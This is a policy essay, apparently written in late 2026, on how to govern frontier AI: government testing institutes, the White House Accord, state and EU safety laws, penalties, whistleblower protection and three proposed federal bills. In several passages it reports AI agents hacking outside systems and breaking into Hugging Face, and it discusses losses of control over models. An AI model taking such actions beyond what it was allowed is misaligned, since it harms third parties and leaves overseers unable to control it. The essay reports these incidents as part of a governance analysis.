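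The obvious remedy is to keep the government's testers separate from its buyers. An agreement could bar the government from using test results to choose suppliers or punish a developer, except when there is an immediate danger to the public. The Commerce Department was a sensible place to put CAISI because it doesn't fight wars or collect intelligence. Informal reporting to the White House undermines that separation, since the same president ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

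### Secret results, voluntary access and state expertise

Despite these conflicts, some tests need a government. The AI Security Institute argued in October 2024 that state testers are uniquely able to use national security information in their work. A private auditor can ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon, but generally can't check the answer against classified records. Intelligence agencies may also know which steps in an attack a hostile group finds hardest, and so which kinds of help from a model would matter most.

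This expertise justifies keeping some results secret, but not all of them. AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* told the public that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated attacks with many steps. That warned defenders without showing anyone how to carry out an attack. CAISSI could publish at least a short notice after each test, such as this invented one:

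> We tested this model for 18 days before its release, with and without its safeguards, on cyberattacks and biological weapons. We reported three serious faults. The developer fixed two before release and will fix the third by 1 March. The developer changed the model after our tests, and we have not tested the final version.

If naming the subjects would help someone find the unrepaired fault, CAISSI could leave them out until the developer had fixed it.

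A notice like this would also show which models the government never tested. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without giving it to the British institute, which it had never bypassed before. The release came five weeks after the institute published its account of the July incident. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but a tester that works by invitation can't be sure of seeing a company's next model if it embarrasses that company. Members of Congress have proposed making tests compulsory, which would give testers a right to the model even if the developer disliked their last report.

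## Choosing between voluntary commitments and binding law

Anthropic didn't break any law when it released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the British institute, because its cooperation was voluntary. Most of what the US federal government asks of AI developers is voluntary too, while California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws. Companies can make a voluntary commitment within weeks and drop it just as quickly. A law takes much longer to pass and is harder to correct, but companies can't withdraw from it.

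### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended), and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
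2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds;
3. an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently;
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the faults get fixed.

The design is sensible because each layer checks the ones before it and the last has power over the company's management. But the Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much it settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves room for later laws or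 regulations.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed these deadlines with the federal task force under Jay Clayton, according to Stan:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
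| Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The Accord's dates make it easier to check, but their order is odd. Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to apply, and it will write those standards itself. Stan points out that the Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive its first audit in 2028 without missing a deadline. Companies also need only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

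A signatory that wanted people to believe its promises could copy them into the safety framework that California requires. It might write:

> By 30 June each year, an outside auditor will tell our board whether the controls in this framework work. We will publish the auditor's conclusions within 30 days.

If the company then missed the date, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The company could still delete the sentence later, but it would have to publish a justification.

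### What became of earlier promises

The Accord is the second set of safety promises AI companies have made to a president. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues examined the first in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored 16 companies, including those that signed after the original seven, against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. They gave credit only for behaviour a company had disclosed publicly.

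OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

0.17 × 16 / 5 ≈ 54 per cent.

Most companies had disclosed nothing that counted toward their score, while a few had disclosed a fair amount. A zero doesn't mean that a company left its weights unguarded, and companies have more reason to say little about security than about any other subject. But a public commitment is of little use if the public can't find out whether the company kept it. None of the Accord's four layers requires anyone to publish anything, so a study of the Accord in two years could find the same lack of disclosure.

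The companies' later conduct suggests that such promises may not last. In Zhu's study, three quarters of the material changes that developers made to existing commitments weakened them or removed them from the framework. A company is most likely to drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when the public most needs the company to keep it.

Voluntary commitments have still been useful. Companies were writing safety frameworks before any statute required them, so California's legislators could make an existing practice compulsory instead of inventing one. Commitments also take effect sooner than laws. If the six companies keep to their dates, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. The Accord makes most sense as a stopgap and a trial of arrangements that a law could later require.

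### Who can punish a breach

Governor Newsom wrote in his veto of California's first frontier AI bill that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable," as quoted in a California State Assembly analysis. The three regimes differ considerably in how clear and enforceable their consequences are.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | California attorney general | New York attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
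| Maximum penalty for a developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 for general-purpose models |
| Whistleblower protection | In the Act, for staff who work on serious risks | None in the Act; general state labour law applies | General EU whistleblower law, which also covers contractors |

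California's maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million line. Because the amount is fixed, it becomes less important as a company grows:

| Annual revenue | SB 53, one violation | RAISE Act, a later violation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | At least 3% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | 3% |

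For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine would be $1 million, equivalent to a one-dollar fine for someone who earns $50,000 a year. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion.

Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, without a test that its framework requires. If there is a one in four chance that the state would find out and win its case, the penalty would have to be

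$100 million / 0.25 = $400 million

before the company would lose money, on average, by breaking its promise. California would have to prove 400 separate violations to reach that figure. The penalty is therefore too small to deter a company that cares only about money. An official finding that a company broke a safety law would probably cost it more than the fine, through lost customers and a lower share price, but that depends on how much customers and investors care.

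A breach also has to be provable. In February 2026, as *Fortune* reported, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high. The watchdog said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber capability came with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it did not think the model had.

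The dispute was over what a company meant by a sentence it had written, and the company was the main authority on that meaning. A watchdog's accusation also has no legal force in California, where only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### Employees as a source of evidence

An attorney general who can't inspect a company depends on insiders to report problems. According to Basu, the *New York Times* revealed on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those staff knew about the danger long before any regulator did.

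SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally and send monthly updates on their response to each one.

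SB 53's whistleblower protection covers too few people. A network engineer who notices that a test environment has an open path to the internet may not be covered, because they may have no formal responsibility for catastrophic risk. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but an open network path may not break any law. SB 53 also does not protect an outside tester who notices the same fault.

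The EU's whistleblower rules protect contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers, and they have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They would probably help an engineer in San Francisco less, because an engineer who lost a job there would have to rely on American courts. California could close most of this gap by protecting anyone who works on a frontier model, whether or not the developer employs them.

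### The case that transparency is too weak

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that it is a good first step for a state but would be a poor federal law, because it lacks a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, standards for what those commitments must achieve, a means of updating the rules, and a power to act in an emergency.

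The point about standards is the most important. According to the advocacy group, SB 53 lets a company declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The law also doesn't require a company to reduce a serious risk it discovers in a model already in use. The company's own framework might require this, but the company can rewrite it. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough."

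The group offered New York's RAISE Act as a better model because the bill then required companies to have reasonable protections and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Four months later, New York replaced most of those requirements with California's approach. No American state now prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous frontier model if the company has made the required disclosures.

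*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Rapid change is a good reason to keep test methods and technical measures out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no standard at all. Legislators can forbid unreasonable risk without specifying how a company must avoid it, as they do for cars and medicines. Courts or regulators can then adjust what counts as reasonable as the technology changes.

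Events in 2026 also support the critics' case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while SB 53 was in force, and state officials concluded that the company didn't have to report it. A law can be defended as a starting point only if legislators build on it, and so far Illinois is the only state to have added an independent check.

### Do binding rules delay products?

Opponents of stronger rules point to Europe, where new AI products often arrive late. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tested this on 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the companies delayed or never released 11 per cent of the models in the EU (about 41) and 7 per cent in the UK (about 26).

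GovAI traced most of the regulatory delays to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. This helps explain the British figure, since Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no AI Act. The gap of 15 models between the EU and Britain could come from other European laws or from companies caring less about some markets. Markeviciute (2026) notes that companies also commonly cite the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when they hold products back.

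The study is good evidence that rules can delay AI products, but the rules that caused the delays covered personal data, not catastrophic risk. It doesn't show that the AI Act is harmless, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the eight-year study, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until after the study ended. Repeating the study in 2028 would be much more informative about safety rules.

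The count also gives a short delay the same weight as a model that was never released in Europe. And companies have a reason to publicly blame regulators for a delay that had several causes, so their explanations may overstate the law's effect.

Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead*, reports a survey by a trade group for app makers in which nearly 60 per cent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products. But so did 44 per cent of small American ones, which were not subject to the AI Act. The survey covered small companies and regulation in general, while the laws on frontier models put their heaviest duties on a few very large companies.

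California's law gives companies little reason to delay a release, because they may publish the required report the same day. A law that makes companies wait for approval, however, works by delaying release, and the length of the delay depends on the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, points out that such an approval requirement constrains companies only as far as the testing centre's capacity allows.

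Suppose five developers each release eight models a year, and testing each model occupies one government team for a month. Testing all 40 models would require four teams. With only two, the government could test 24 and would have to hold back the other 16 or allow their release without testing. Underfunding the testing program therefore either delays safe models or allows the release of dangerous ones, so companies and safety advocates both have reason to want it properly staffed.

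### Three federal bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills to regulate frontier developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she proposed in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

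*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three AI bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
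| Power over release | Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| Federal safety standards | Yes, and models must meet them | Approval needed for each advanced model | No binding standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Support | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democratic sponsor | Democratic sponsor; talks with Obernolte continue |

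The systems differ in practice mainly when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. Under MONITOR's licensing system, the company must wait for approval, while under the other two it can release the model unless the government acts. Licensing is safer if the regulator is competent and quick, but it gives officials great power over companies they may dislike. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to want firm limits on that power.

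FRONTIER's original text included such limits. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, unless extended with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had no such chance to respond before the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

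The July penalties were also much larger than the states'. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Ignoring a provisional order for its full 45 days could cost a company $450 million, which would give even a very large developer reason to comply.

The July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would close one of the worst gaps in the state laws by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have qualified. The bill would also give auditors a reason to report problems they find. A verification organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

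But the bill's test of acceptable risk is troubling. A developer's safeguards would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion,

so the model passes. The developer and its customers would get much of the benefit, while the losses would fall largely on people who had no say. A limit on the size of the risk itself would protect them better.

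The July text would also have let the regulator raise the computing threshold to exclude models that had become harmless, but not lower it to cover a small, distilled model that had become dangerous.

### Liability and the pace of development

SAFE AI's liability rule would help victims most directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Ordinarily, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to show that the developer had been careless, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Under the rule, the company might only have to show whose agents broke in and what damage they did, depending on how the final text treats fault.

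Liability has an advantage over fines because the amount owed grows with the harm and legislators don't have to predict how the harm will happen. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the way to attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but also as the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. Liability works least well for the worst disasters. If a disaster costs $5 trillion and the developer is worth $1 trillion, the victims can't recover most of their losses, and the company has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it could pay. Risks of that size require prevention through standards and tests.

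SAFE AI is also the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It would let the federal testing centre limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk, which suggests that the power could matter soon.

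Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the standards and tests would not begin until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues, who openly favour strong legislation, call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is unavoidable because the government must first hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could shorten it for duties that need little preparation, such as reporting incidents.

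### A floor or a ceiling

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. A federal floor sets minimum duties and lets states add to them, while a ceiling stops states from going further. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI. CSIS traces that policy through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order in December 2025, and the White House's recommendations to Congress in March 2026. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a general override has to come from Congress.

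For much of 2026, the leading federal proposals would have set safety rules in exchange for limits on state law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft of June 2026, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on their use or deployment. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also have extended the expiring 2015 act on sharing cyber threat information until 2035. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law.

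The July version of FRONTIER named the California, New York and Illinois statutes it aimed to override. A September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs called SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for states to set their own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

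Supporters of a federal ceiling on state rules have a reasonable complaint about duplication. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that FRONTIER's original sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. State rules are fairly consistent at present because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, but duplication could get worse if thirty states each wrote their own incident form.

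Congress could solve that by having every state accept the same federal form and add questions only where its own law requires more. States could still set higher standards. SB 53 already allows something similar for incident reports, since California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own.

The case against a ceiling is that Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that many state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, while updating a federal law can take years even when everyone agrees on the change. Illinois restored the independent audit nine months after California left it out, which no state could have done under the ceiling in the July bill. A ceiling would be easier to justify if the federal rules were at least as strong as the best state law and a federal agency could tighten them without waiting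 for Congress.

Any of these bills may take a long time to pass. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A narrower bill might have better prospects. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that Commerce would decide which models to cover and have to tell congressional leaders about the worst incidents within 48 hours. The bill would give the federal government a legal right to information that it now has to request, but it would not set a safety standard.

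The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the Accord's first deadline and two days after New York's law takes effect. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
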